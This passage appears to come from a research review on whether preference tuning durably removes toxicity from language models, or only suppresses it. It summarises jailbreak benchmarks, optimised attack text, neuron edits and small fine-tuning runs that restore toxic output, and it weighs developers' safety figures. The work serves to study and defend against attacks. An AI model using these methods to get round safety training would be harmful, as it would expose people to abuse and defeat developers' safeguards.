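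Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also trained the two largest models at a very low learning rate, 0.00000002, which is a fiftieth of the rate they used for the smallest model in SFT and DPO. This probably limited the change, but the training still had an effect. Agreement with stereotypes rose sharply, and failures to recognise immoral actions fell from 57% to about 40% on average.

Scoring is the least likely cause of the different results. Both teams used Perspective to measure toxicity, and each used the same settings before and after tuning. Drawing 5 samples instead of 25 lowers the maximum score both before and after tuning, but it wouldn't eliminate a 72% reduction.

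The reason Alami and colleagues' pairs worked so well is less obvious. They came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that covers crime, drugs and weapons as well as abuse, and many of the rejected replies must have been dangerous without being rude. The team published no toxicity scores for the pairs. Tuning may have taught Falcon to decline harmful requests in general, including demands for toxic language. If so, the reduction would come mostly from refusals, which are a reasonable response to such demands, but the result would be little evidence of how the model writes when it does answer.

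The two studies differ in too many respects to settle this. Tuning Falcon on the general pairs, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the pairs matter.

### Is preference tuning sufficient?

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami and colleagues conclude that preference optimization methods "can be sufficient for building safe and robust models". Their main evidence covers harmful replies of all kinds and comes from ALERT, a public test set with about 14,000 plain harmful requests and 31,000 versions with a stock attack added. The replies were classified by Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier. The table shows the share classified as unsafe before tuning, after DPO, and after robust DPO, a variant that allows for some wrongly labelled pairs.

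| Kind of request | Falcon 11B before tuning | After DPO | After robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 35.6% | 0.70% | 0.14% |
| Text added after the request | 46.5% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Text added before the request | 50.5% | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| Altered words | 30.1% | 0.51% | 0.15% |
| Telling the model to drop its rules | 61.5% | 3.05% | 0.01% |
| All attacks together | 45.6% | 1.04% | 0.06% |

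On these figures, the reduction in toxicity carries over almost completely from plain requests to stock attacks. DPO's relative reduction is 98.0% on plain requests and 97.7% on attacks, and robust DPO's is 99.6% and 99.9%. This is strong evidence that preference tuning protects a model against more than the simplest form of a request.

However, the results depended heavily on the tuning method. After tuning with ORPO, which, unlike DPO, does not use a frozen copy of the base model, 33% of attacks still succeeded. The rate of unsafe replies to plain hate-speech requests rose from 15.7% to 19.3% with ORPO, whereas DPO cut it to 0.02%. The attack results are not broken down by subject, so it is unclear whether attacks that asked for hate speech failed as often as the rest.

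A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee low toxicity. Alami and colleagues found that a method called SPPO cut attack success to 8%, compared with 33% for ORPO, but reduced toxicity the least. Llama Guard and Perspective measure different things, and the ranking of methods depends on which tool is used.

This evidence is not enough to support the word "sufficient". ALERT's attacks existed before Alami and colleagues tuned Falcon, and nobody adjusted them to the tuned models. The team did not try optimised attacks either. Real attackers can change a prompt that fails, try again, and keep whatever works. The results therefore show that tuning defeats a known list of attacks. This is useful, since most people who attack a chatbot probably copy a prompt from somewhere, but the results don't show how well the model would resist someone who tailors attacks to it.

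About 320 of the 31,000 known attacks still succeeded after DPO, so someone trying them in random order could expect a success after about a hundred attempts. After robust DPO, about 19 succeeded, and a success would take about 1,700 attempts. Counts this small are sensitive to errors by the judge, Llama Guard. If it missed one unsafe reply in every thousand replies, it would have missed about 31 after robust DPO, more than the 19 it found.

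The results also leave open whether the tuned models refuse too often. All of ALERT's prompts ask for something harmful, so a model that declined every request would score perfectly. This is a realistic worry, since Lim and colleagues' Singlish model refused 69% of harmless prompts after DPO. In Alami and colleagues' tests of general ability, the tuned models mostly stayed close to the original except in mathematics, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

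### What developers report in 2026

The largest developers now publish a system card with each major model, describing its safety tests. The reported scores for hate are high. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared several models on disallowed content, and their scores for hate ranged from 0.965 to 1.000. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on hate between GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous ChatGPT model.

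The test may be too small to detect a difference between the models. The hate scores in that comparison are 0.965, 0.982 and 1.000, which would match two, one and no failures on 57 prompts. A larger set could produce the same scores, but if there were only 57 prompts, a gap of two failures would easily arise by chance.

OpenAI's scores measure something narrower than toxicity. The main metric in the GPT-5.6 card is whether a reply contains anything OpenAI's policies disallow, so a rude poem that targets no one would probably pass. Language models grade the replies, according to the GPT-5 card, so their grading errors affect these scores too.

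The cards also do not separate ordinary prompts from adversarial ones in a way that would allow a test of transfer. The GPT-5 card describes an older, standard set of prompts and a harder set of mostly multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. Both sets test for disallowed content, so neither consists of ordinary prompts. By GPT-5.6, scores on the standard set were so high that the set barely distinguished between models, and OpenAI reported the harder set instead.

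OpenAI built that set around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Choosing prompts this way also puts older models at a disadvantage, because if a model fails a prompt partly by bad luck, a newer model with the same weakness will often pass it.

The clearest recent improvement on hate is in voice models. OpenAI turned difficult synthetic prompts into audio and played them to its voice models. The hate score, where higher is better, rose from 0.87 for the older voice mode to 1.00 for GPT-Live-1, and from 0.82 to 0.98 for the smaller versions. These are different models, though, so the change could come from any part of their training.

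The published conclusions on adversarial requests are broader, covering many kinds of harmful request, so a model could improve on fraud or violence while its handling of abuse stayed the same. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol both to challenging requests from real use and to attacks by human testers, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless replies when a user made a single harmful request, with few unnecessary refusals, and that it behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in longer conversations. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 similar to its earlier models on prompts related to its usage policy.

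With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "harassment" and "hate" tests because they overlapped, which makes insults to individuals harder to track in its figures. If a later model became more willing to bully a named person but less willing to attack a minority, the combined score might not change.

The figures also describe products with several layers of protection. For sexual content, OpenAI adds a safeguard outside the model. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. Separate classifiers guard Claude Fable 5 against some kinds of misuse and pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another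 on its answers). Toxic language is not on that list, so defence against it probably depends more on the model's training.

To measure the effect of preference tuning, a developer would have to run the same requests on the model from before that stage, without the system prompt or outside safeguards. Ouyang and colleagues published a comparison of successive training stages in 2022. Their most important result was an increase in toxicity that the final model's scores alone would not have shown.

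## Whether toxicity is removed or only suppressed

A tuned model may score low on toxicity because it can no longer write abuse, or because it still can but rarely does. The two cases look the same on ordinary prompts, but an adversarial prompt might bring back an ability that training had only suppressed. Researchers have therefore compared the internal workings of models before and after tuning.

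### Vectors that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues tuned GPT-2 medium with DPO on Wikipedia prompts, then examined the tuned model. For each token, the model has a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's 24 layers adds to these numbers, and the final values determine the probabilities for the next token.

Much of what a layer adds comes from a block of 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and for a residual stream $x$ the block adds

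$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

The activation $m_i$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to the key, and it sets how much of the value vector the neuron adds. The GeLU function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values just below zero.

Some value vectors make toxic words more likely. To find them, Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 value vectors closest in direction to their toxicity probe, the simple classifier that had helped generate their training pairs. One of these vectors mainly promotes swearwords, another promotes words such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical", and another promotes "coward" and "disgrace". Subtracting just the swearword vector from the last layer of the untuned model lowered average toxicity on the challenge subset from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

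The toxic neurons were all still there after DPO. Every set of weights in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 would mean that the direction had not changed. But the toxic neurons fired less strongly, because tuning had shifted the residual stream so that it no longer matched their keys as well.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to slight changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of the neurons these vectors belong to are inactive on provocative prompts, but GeLU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. A change to its value vector therefore pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction, and thousands of these pushes together move it away from the toxic keys. The researchers suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalises drift from the base model.

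They then reversed the effect without training, by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. Average toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to the untuned model's 0.453. The model's ability to predict Wikipedia text hardly changed.

Suppose, for example, that $x \cdot k_i$ for a toxic neuron is 2.0 before tuning, which gives an activation of about 1.95. Tuning shifts $x$ so that the product falls to 0.3 and the activation to about 0.19. Making the key ten times as long raises the product to 3.0 and the activation to about 3.0, higher than before tuning. If tuning had made the product negative, a longer key would not have made the neuron fire, because multiplying by 10 doesn't change the sign. The success of the edit therefore suggests that some toxic neurons were still firing weakly in the tuned model.

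### How much of the reduction those neurons explain

Amplifying a few neurons can restore toxicity even if tuning reduced it mainly through other neurons, so restoring it this way doesn't show that the amplified neurons were producing it before tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested which neurons account for the reduction. They took an untuned model, set a group of neurons to their average activations after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, changing only those should reproduce most of its effect. The table shows the share of DPO's reduction that two such interventions reproduced. The last column is calculated from the paper's toxicity scores.

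| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All four groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons matter most in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, but even there they explain less than a quarter of the reduction. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) similarly found that deleting the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3, apparently because the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same words.

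The four groups of neurons differ in whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before tuning. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. Both changes move the residual stream away from toxicity.

This explanation is less specific than it sounds, because the groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is between 52% and 58% of all the neurons studied. Copying only these neurons' changes leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic, so it isn't surprising that the intervention matches or exceeds the effect of tuning. The more informative finding is that no small set of neurons is enough to reproduce that effect.

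Yang and colleagues conclude that "pre-trained harmful capabilities are merely thinly masked", and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could reactivate them. As evidence, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% each, without training, and lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models. A change of that size could presumably raise toxicity too. But their changes were coordinated, with each neuron moving in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Much of the effect of a random disturbance of the same size would cancel out, so an attacker would need one that moves most of the neurons in the direction that raises toxicity.

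### Whether toxicity stays readable

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested whether a probe can still detect toxicity from a model's activations after tuning. A pretrained model, Gemma-3-1B, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. Either an ordinary text classifier or a set of probes chose the least and most toxic replies as the preference pair. After DPO, the researchers trained new probes on the tuned model.

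| What chose the preference pairs | Toxic replies after tuning | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before tuning, 23% of replies were toxic. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Probes could still detect toxicity in all three models, though less well after the ordinary, classifier-based tuning.

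These numbers are uncertain because each row describes a single training run and the toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four replies. A model that writes fewer toxic replies also gives a new probe fewer examples to learn from, which could lower the probe's AUC even if the model represents toxicity the same way as before.

Detecting toxicity in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model has a suppressed ability to produce it. The probes read activations from replies that the model had written, so a high AUC shows that the activations differ between rude and civil replies. A network needs some such difference to avoid rudeness. The paper acknowledges that it can't tell whether training against probes removed toxic processing or only changed the output.

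### From suppression to weak transfer

Lee and colleagues present their finding as an explanation of why attacks on tuned models succeed. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The tuned model is still able to write toxic text.
2. Someone who edits the model's weights or activations can bring the toxic text back.
3. So some prompt can bring it back too.
4. Attackers can find that prompt.

If all of this is right, a reduction in toxicity measured on ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of how a model will behave under an optimised attack.

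The tuned models can almost certainly still write abuse, but their near-identical weights before and after tuning are weak evidence for this. Those small changes cut toxicity by more than half, so a small change in weights can have a large effect. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also found cosine similarities very close to 1 for the neurons' keys and values after using their own method, which held up much better under attack. The tuned models' output is better evidence. Its toxicity still averaged about 0.2 on the challenge subset without any attack, so the models could still write abuse.

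Removing toxicity completely may not be desirable, because a model with no representation of insults could hardly translate a quarrel in a novel or help moderate a forum.

### What editing restores

The second step depends on whether an edit restores the toxicity that tuning took away or adds new toxicity. Amplifying toxic neurons tenfold might make almost any model more toxic. Lee and colleagues' published comparison lacks a useful control, untuned GPT-2 with the same seven keys amplified. If its toxicity also rose by 0.25, the edit would look less like undoing the tuning and more like adding toxicity independently.

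Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried an edit that comes closer to reversing DPO. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the activations of the tuned and untuned models on toxic text, then removed that direction while the tuned model generated text. If DPO had only added a fixed shift to each layer, this should have restored most of the lost toxicity.

It restored much less. On the challenge subset, the toxicity score of the DPO-tuned GPT-2 medium rose from 0.224 to 0.315, about 31% of the way back to its untuned score of 0.513. Gemma 2B's score rose only from 0.244 to 0.248, about 2% of the way back to 0.486. An average shift therefore describes only part of what DPO did to GPT-2, and hardly any of what it did to Gemma. Some other edit could still restore the rest, but the amount of toxicity that editing brings back varies greatly between models.

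### From an edited model to a prompt

The argument is weakest where it extends results from editing a model to prompting it. Editing can set the model's activations to any values, including ones that no prompt can produce.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this difference formally in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They study steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token. The number of possible prompts is huge but finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Each prompt leads to one point in a continuous space, which leaves gaps that no prompt reaches. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state falls into one of these gaps with probability 1.

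The proof covers both random vectors and those researchers usually extract by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered state match a real prompt's state at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next token. In experiments on three models, the researchers failed to reproduce the steered states, either by trying to convert them back into prompts or by using long prompts full of examples.

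But an attacker doesn't need to reproduce the steered states exactly. The proof concerns only exact equality, so it would hold even if some prompt came within a billionth of a steered state. Many internal states can lead to the same insult, so a prompt could produce toxic text by a different internal route from the one an editor used. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to Lee and colleagues' amplification, which changed the weights instead of adding a fixed vector. Mishra and colleagues have shown that a successful edit does not imply a successful prompt, but they haven't shown that no such prompt exists.

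Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for almost every possible setting of its weights, a GPT-style network can produce any output, including toxic text, from some input. This does not contradict Mishra and colleagues' proof, because Jiang and Haghtalab's inputs are lists of arbitrary vectors, whereas a text prompt can supply only the vectors that stand for tokens. The input that produces a given output may therefore not correspond to any text.

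Their result is also too general to support the argument that toxicity is only suppressed. It holds for almost any weights, so it would apply equally to a model that had never seen an insult in training. If the result were enough to show suppression, researchers would not need to look for toxic vectors or edit anything.

It can be trivial to show that some text prompt makes a model produce toxic output, because many models will often repeat an insult when asked. The prompts that matter are those that make a model write new abuse, and their existence is much harder to prove. Wolf and colleagues' theorem guarantees that such prompts exist, but only for a model that behaves like a mixture with a persistently toxic component.

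So the third step is probably true of most current models, but not because of the editing experiments. Only experiments can show how often an attacker can find such a prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab likewise note that their proof does not guarantee that anyone could find the input with a feasible amount of computation.

### Can attackers find the prompt?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran an optimised attack on their DPO-tuned models, using the internal workings of both the tuned and the untuned model to search for text to add to the prompts. The table gives average toxicity on the challenge subset.

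| | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| After DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| After DPO, under the attack | 0.660 | 0.269 |

In GPT-2 medium, the attack made the tuned model more toxic than the untuned model had been without an attack. In Gemma 2B, it reversed only about a tenth of the reduction in toxicity from tuning. The two models had similar scores before the attack, so those scores did not predict the difference.

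The GPT-2 result confirms that a prompt can sometimes have the same effect as an edit, or a larger one. But it doesn't show what proportion of toxicity tuning removes under attack, because the comparison doesn't include the untuned model's score with the same kind of added text. The search could have found text that is provocative in its own right, which would raise the untuned model's toxicity too. If the untuned model had scored 0.80 under attack, tuning would still have removed 18% of its toxicity. The tuned model's score of 0.660 under attack makes it more plausible that the text is provocative in its own right, since undoing the tuning would only bring the score back to about 0.513.

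The small rise in DPO-tuned Gemma's score under attack is weak evidence that DPO made it robust, because the attack seems to have worked badly on Gemma in general. When the researchers attacked versions of Gemma that they had detoxified with four other methods, none of the scores rose by more than 0.033. In GPT-2, the score rose most after DPO, by 0.436. The next largest rise was 0.117, for negative preference optimization (NPO), a related method that mainly trains the model away from rejected replies. The paper's table has no margins of error, so it isn't clear how much of that gap another run would reproduce.

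The researchers also tuned the two models differently. They trained all of GPT-2's weights but used adapters for Gemma, and they changed the learning rate, batch size and penalty for drifting from the base model. Any of these differences could help explain the results, as could the models' size or architecture. A stronger search for adversarial prompts might also have made Gemma produce toxic text too.

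The attack assumes more access than most attackers have. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and often the pretrained version too, but an attacker has neither for a model behind a company's service. They would have to find the text using another model and hope it also works on this one.

### Preference tuning compared with plain fine-tuning

Attack text optimised on some language models often fails on others. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested such text on 13 open models. It worked inconsistently, and hardly at all on the six versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling that developers had trained for safety with reinforcement learning from human preferences or with DPO. Text optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did not work even on the 13-billion-parameter version.

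Attacking the preference-tuned models directly was also hard. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each search for an attack, and used Llama Guard to count harmful replies to 25 requests. For the larger Llama 2 chat model, three searches raised the share of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three failed completely. After 100 steps of the search, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a Starling model showed no increase. By then, the share had risen by 40 points or more for most of the models that had learned safety only by imitating example replies.

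One of those imitators was the pretrained Llama 2, fine-tuned on replies written by the Llama 2 chat model. It was almost as safe as the chat model on plain harmful requests, but far less robust to an optimised attack, which overcame its safety training within a few steps.

In their one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset twice, once with plain fine-tuning and once with DPO. The DPO version was just as easy and as quick to break, so the comparison does not support the conclusion that preference tuning makes models robust. They suggest that the model was too small or the training data insufficient for DPO to work properly. That is possible, but it means that something other than the choice of method must account for much of the difference in robustness between models. Human testers had also attacked several of the robust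 models extensively during development, a step that plain fine-tuning on a few thousand replies does not include.

The weak DPO models in both studies were small and tuned on a single dataset. But Gemma 2B resisted after equally narrow training, so narrow training alone doesn't fully explain the weakness.

Llama Guard does not measure toxicity as such, so the most relevant part of Meade and colleagues' study is a set of 178 requests for hate speech. On the fine-tuned models, attack text that the search had optimised for other harmful requests generally also worked on the hate speech requests. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test for toxicity that compares a large preference-tuned model with its untuned version.

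The results for chat models count against the last step of the argument from suppression, because how easily a model can be edited is a poor measure of how hard it is to attack through prompts. Research that Mishra and colleagues cite found that changing a single internal direction can switch off refusals in chat models, so the editing is easy. Yet a day of automated search often found no prompt that worked on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues do not claim that no such prompt exists, and better searches may well find one.

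### Later fine-tuning

Further training can also bring toxicity back. This is a separate problem from transfer, but it matters to anyone who adapts an open model. It is also another way to test whether tuning has removed toxicity or only suppressed it. If training on a few examples restores the toxicity, the model probably kept the ability to produce it.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO models on ten toxic examples from the original preference pairs. On the challenge subset, GPT-2 medium's toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.357, recovering 46% of what DPO had removed. Gemma 2B's rose from 0.244 to 0.304, recovering 25%. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model to swear from scratch, so this is decent evidence that much of the ability had survived DPO.

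GPT-2's score rose only to 0.237 when the team used non-toxic examples from the same pairs. For Gemma, the paper reports identical scores, to three decimal places, after toxic and non-toxic examples on both test sets. That looks like a copying error, so it's unclear whether the non-toxic examples restored any of Gemma's toxicity.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, studied a more common situation. They took six small models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned each on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They trained only adapters, for one pass through the data. The table shows the share of toxic replies to 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts. Microsoft has not released pretrained versions of its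 Phi models.

| Model | Pretrained | After the developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The classifier detects abuse aimed at groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, so these figures don't cover all toxicity. The developers' tuning also included more than preference tuning. Still, the first two columns are a useful check on transfer. In Llama 3.1 and both Gemma models, the developers' tuning cut toxic replies by 52% to 87% on random openings and by 49% to 89% on severely toxic ones. The reduction carried over well to the harsher prompts, although the percentages for random openings are based on only about 13 to 21 toxic replies from each pretrained model.

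Fine-tuning on Dolly then reversed most of the reduction in Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2-2B, and raised toxicity in Gemma-2B well above the pretrained level. Llama 2 showed no credible change.

Hawkins and colleagues offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may make a model forget its safety training, in which case its toxicity should return towards the pretrained rate. Or the model may be learning the style of the new data, in which case different models should end up with similar rates after training on the same data. Their results seem to fit the second explanation better. After fine-tuning on Dolly, all six models have toxicity rates between 5.8% and 8.8%, compared with 0.6% to 6.3% before. Forgetting alone would have left Llama 2 the most toxic of the four models with a known pretrained rate and Gemma-2B the least, but the order was reversed.

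With so few models, this is only suggestive, and both processes could be involved. Fine-tuning the pretrained models on Dolly as well would help to separate the two processes. If the pretrained models ended up with about the same toxicity rates as the developer-tuned models after this fine-tuning, the data would largely determine the result. A rise in toxicity after fine-tuning would then be poor evidence that the developer's training had merely suppressed it.

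Models fine-tuned and shared online by other people were just as unpredictable. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 gave toxic replies to 10.0% of prompts, up from 6.3%. A version of Gemma-2-2B altered to stop it refusing requests was only slightly more toxic than the original, at 0.8% compared with 0.6%. One variant of Phi-3-mini rose from 3.5% to 10.0%, even though, judging by its name, it was tuned with ORPO, itself a preference-tuning method. There was no obvious pattern by language. On severely toxic prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned for German became less toxic and one tuned for Chinese became more so. None of the shared models came with published safety results, so people who downloaded them could only learn of these changes by running their own tests.

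## Training methods meant to hold under attack

Most of the preference pairs described so far contain no attacks. To make models more robust, some researchers add attacks, or substitutes that are easier to produce, to the training data. Others try to erase the internal features that toxic text depends on, so that fewer of them remain for an attack to reactivate.

### Training on written attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted about 105,000 attack tactics from real chatbot conversations and used a language model to combine them and turn plain harmful requests into disguised ones. The resulting dataset of 262,000 examples pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and includes plain and disguised versions of both kinds of request.

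The team trained copies of the pretrained Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general instructions and added different parts of this safety data. The table's first three result columns show how often each copy complied with harmful requests. The last column shows how often it continued hateful ToxiGen statements with toxic text.

| Safety data added | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Older attack templates | Toxic replies, ToxiGen |
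|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 4.5% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 0.2% |

Compared with training on no safety data, training on plain examples cut compliance with plain requests by 97% but compliance with disguised ones by only 19%. This is a clear failure of transfer, and the experiment can show it because it measured compliance with both kinds of request before and after safety training. The "before" model is a copy trained without safety data, rather than the same model at an earlier stage, but it serves the same purpose. Training on disguised examples transferred better, cutting compliance with plain requests by 65%, though the model still complied with a fifth of them. Only training on both kinds of example worked well on both kinds of request.

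The 1.7% figure overstates the benefit of the training, because the same process generated the disguised requests for both training and testing. On the older templates, which come from a different source, training on the combined data cut compliance by 79%. Training on attacks therefore helps against other written attacks, but less than it does on the team's own test set.

Training on a known list of attacks can help much less. Another copy of the model was trained on existing, publicly available safety data, which included prompts from the same collection as the older templates. Its compliance fell from 66.0% to 27.3% on those templates, but only from 71.0% to 67.7% on the new disguised requests.

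Only the ToxiGen column measures toxicity, and it is a poor guide to the others. The team had filtered some refusals out of the general instruction data. A copy of the model trained with those refusals left in gave toxic replies to only 3.3% of ToxiGen prompts, a reduction of 95%, but still complied with 60.4% of disguised requests, a reduction of 15%. The disguised requests also concern fraud, privacy and misinformation, so the two tests don't cover the same things. Even so, a developer who saw only the ToxiGen result would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attacks.

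A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack. A copy trained only on the harmful requests refused 54% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 1.6%.

All of this was supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports how often published Tulu 2 models complied with disguised requests, with and without a DPO stage. The rate was higher with DPO at every size. It was 67.8% with DPO and 63.6% without for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 68.5% with and 60.4% without for the 70-billion-parameter model. That DPO stage used general preference data, so the result resembles InstructGPT's greater tendency to follow offensive instructions. We can infer little from it about DPO on preference pairs that include attacks.

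The results from the public safety data may help explain why the rejected replies matter. Much of the data came from preference datasets, and the team trained the model to imitate the preferred replies. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose slightly, from 59.1% to 66.0%. The researchers suspect that a preferred reply is often better than its alternative without being good in itself. Alami and colleagues trained on similar pairs but used both replies, and they got very large reductions. They started from a different model, so this comparison is only suggestive.

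### Attacking the embeddings instead of the words

Preference tuning can include attacks, but searching for attack text during training is slow. One earlier method needed about 2,570 passes through the model per attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts tokens into before processing them. Software can adjust these numbers gradually, unlike words, so each attack takes only 20 passes.

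Their method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), starts with a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y_w$ and a harmful reply $y_l$. Software adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to the request's embeddings and adjusts it in ten steps to make the harmful reply more likely. The model then trains on the disturbed request, with the loss

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right]^2$$

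The two logarithms are the same log-ratios as in DPO, except that the model being trained receives the disturbed request while the frozen copy receives the clean one. The square comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that sets a target for the gap between the log-ratios instead of always rewarding a wider one. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is 2. Training therefore aims to make the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's about 7.4 times as high in the model under attack as in the frozen copy.

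It wasn't obvious that this would help against written attacks, which add or replace whole words. The disturbance is at most about a tenth of the size of a typical embedding, probably too small to turn one word into another. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the tuned models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded before and after CAPO.

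| Written attack | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Text found by automated search, added to the request | 25% → 0% | 70% → 17.5% |
| Attack template refined by automated search | 12.5% → 0% | 12.5% → 5% |
| Request reworded by another language model | 40% → 0% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Prompt filled with examples of compliance | 85% → 17.5% | 42% → 0% |

Robustness carried over to written attacks, but unevenly. The exact figures are uncertain because, with only 40 requests, even a model that never failed in the test could have a true failure rate of about 7%. The paper's bar chart also shows 0% for Gemma where the table has 5% and 12.5%.

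In a control experiment, the researchers ran the same preference tuning without disturbances. The success rate of the searched-for text changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40, falling for Gemma and rising for Phi. Preference pairs with plain harmful requests therefore gave these models almost no extra protection against an optimised attack, and the protection came from adding the disturbances. Both models had already had safety training, so they may have had little left to learn from plain requests.

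The wording of the training requests still mattered. Nearly all were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". When the researchers rephrased the test requests politely, Phi's compliance fell from 25% to 0% after CAPO, but Gemma's rose slightly, from 5% to 10%.

These experiments measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity, and the preferred reply was always the same short refusal. A model continuing a half-finished sentence has no request to refuse, so it is unclear how well the method would work on provocative text. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that perturbations of unlimited size still made every model they tried give harmful replies. CAPO had made such replies harder to elicit but had not removed the models' ability to give them.

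### How REPO tries to erase toxicity

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried to remove the ability itself with representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO). It uses the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, but acts on the model's internal activations instead of the probabilities of whole replies. Training works as follows:

1. Each prompt has a civil continuation to retain and a toxic one to forget. The team used the pairs that Lee and colleagues had built from Wikipedia sentences.
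2. On the civil text, a loss penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities from those of a frozen copy of the original. This anchors the model to its original behaviour.
3. A discriminator, a small extra network, reads the activations at each token in the model's last block of layers. It estimates the probability that the token comes from a toxic example.
4. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes. The same error signal also passes back into the language model, but with its sign reversed, so the language model changes in whatever way causes the discriminator to make more mistakes.

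In symbols, with $\theta$ for the language model's weights and $\phi$ for the discriminator's:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\phi), \qquad \min_\phi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\phi)$$

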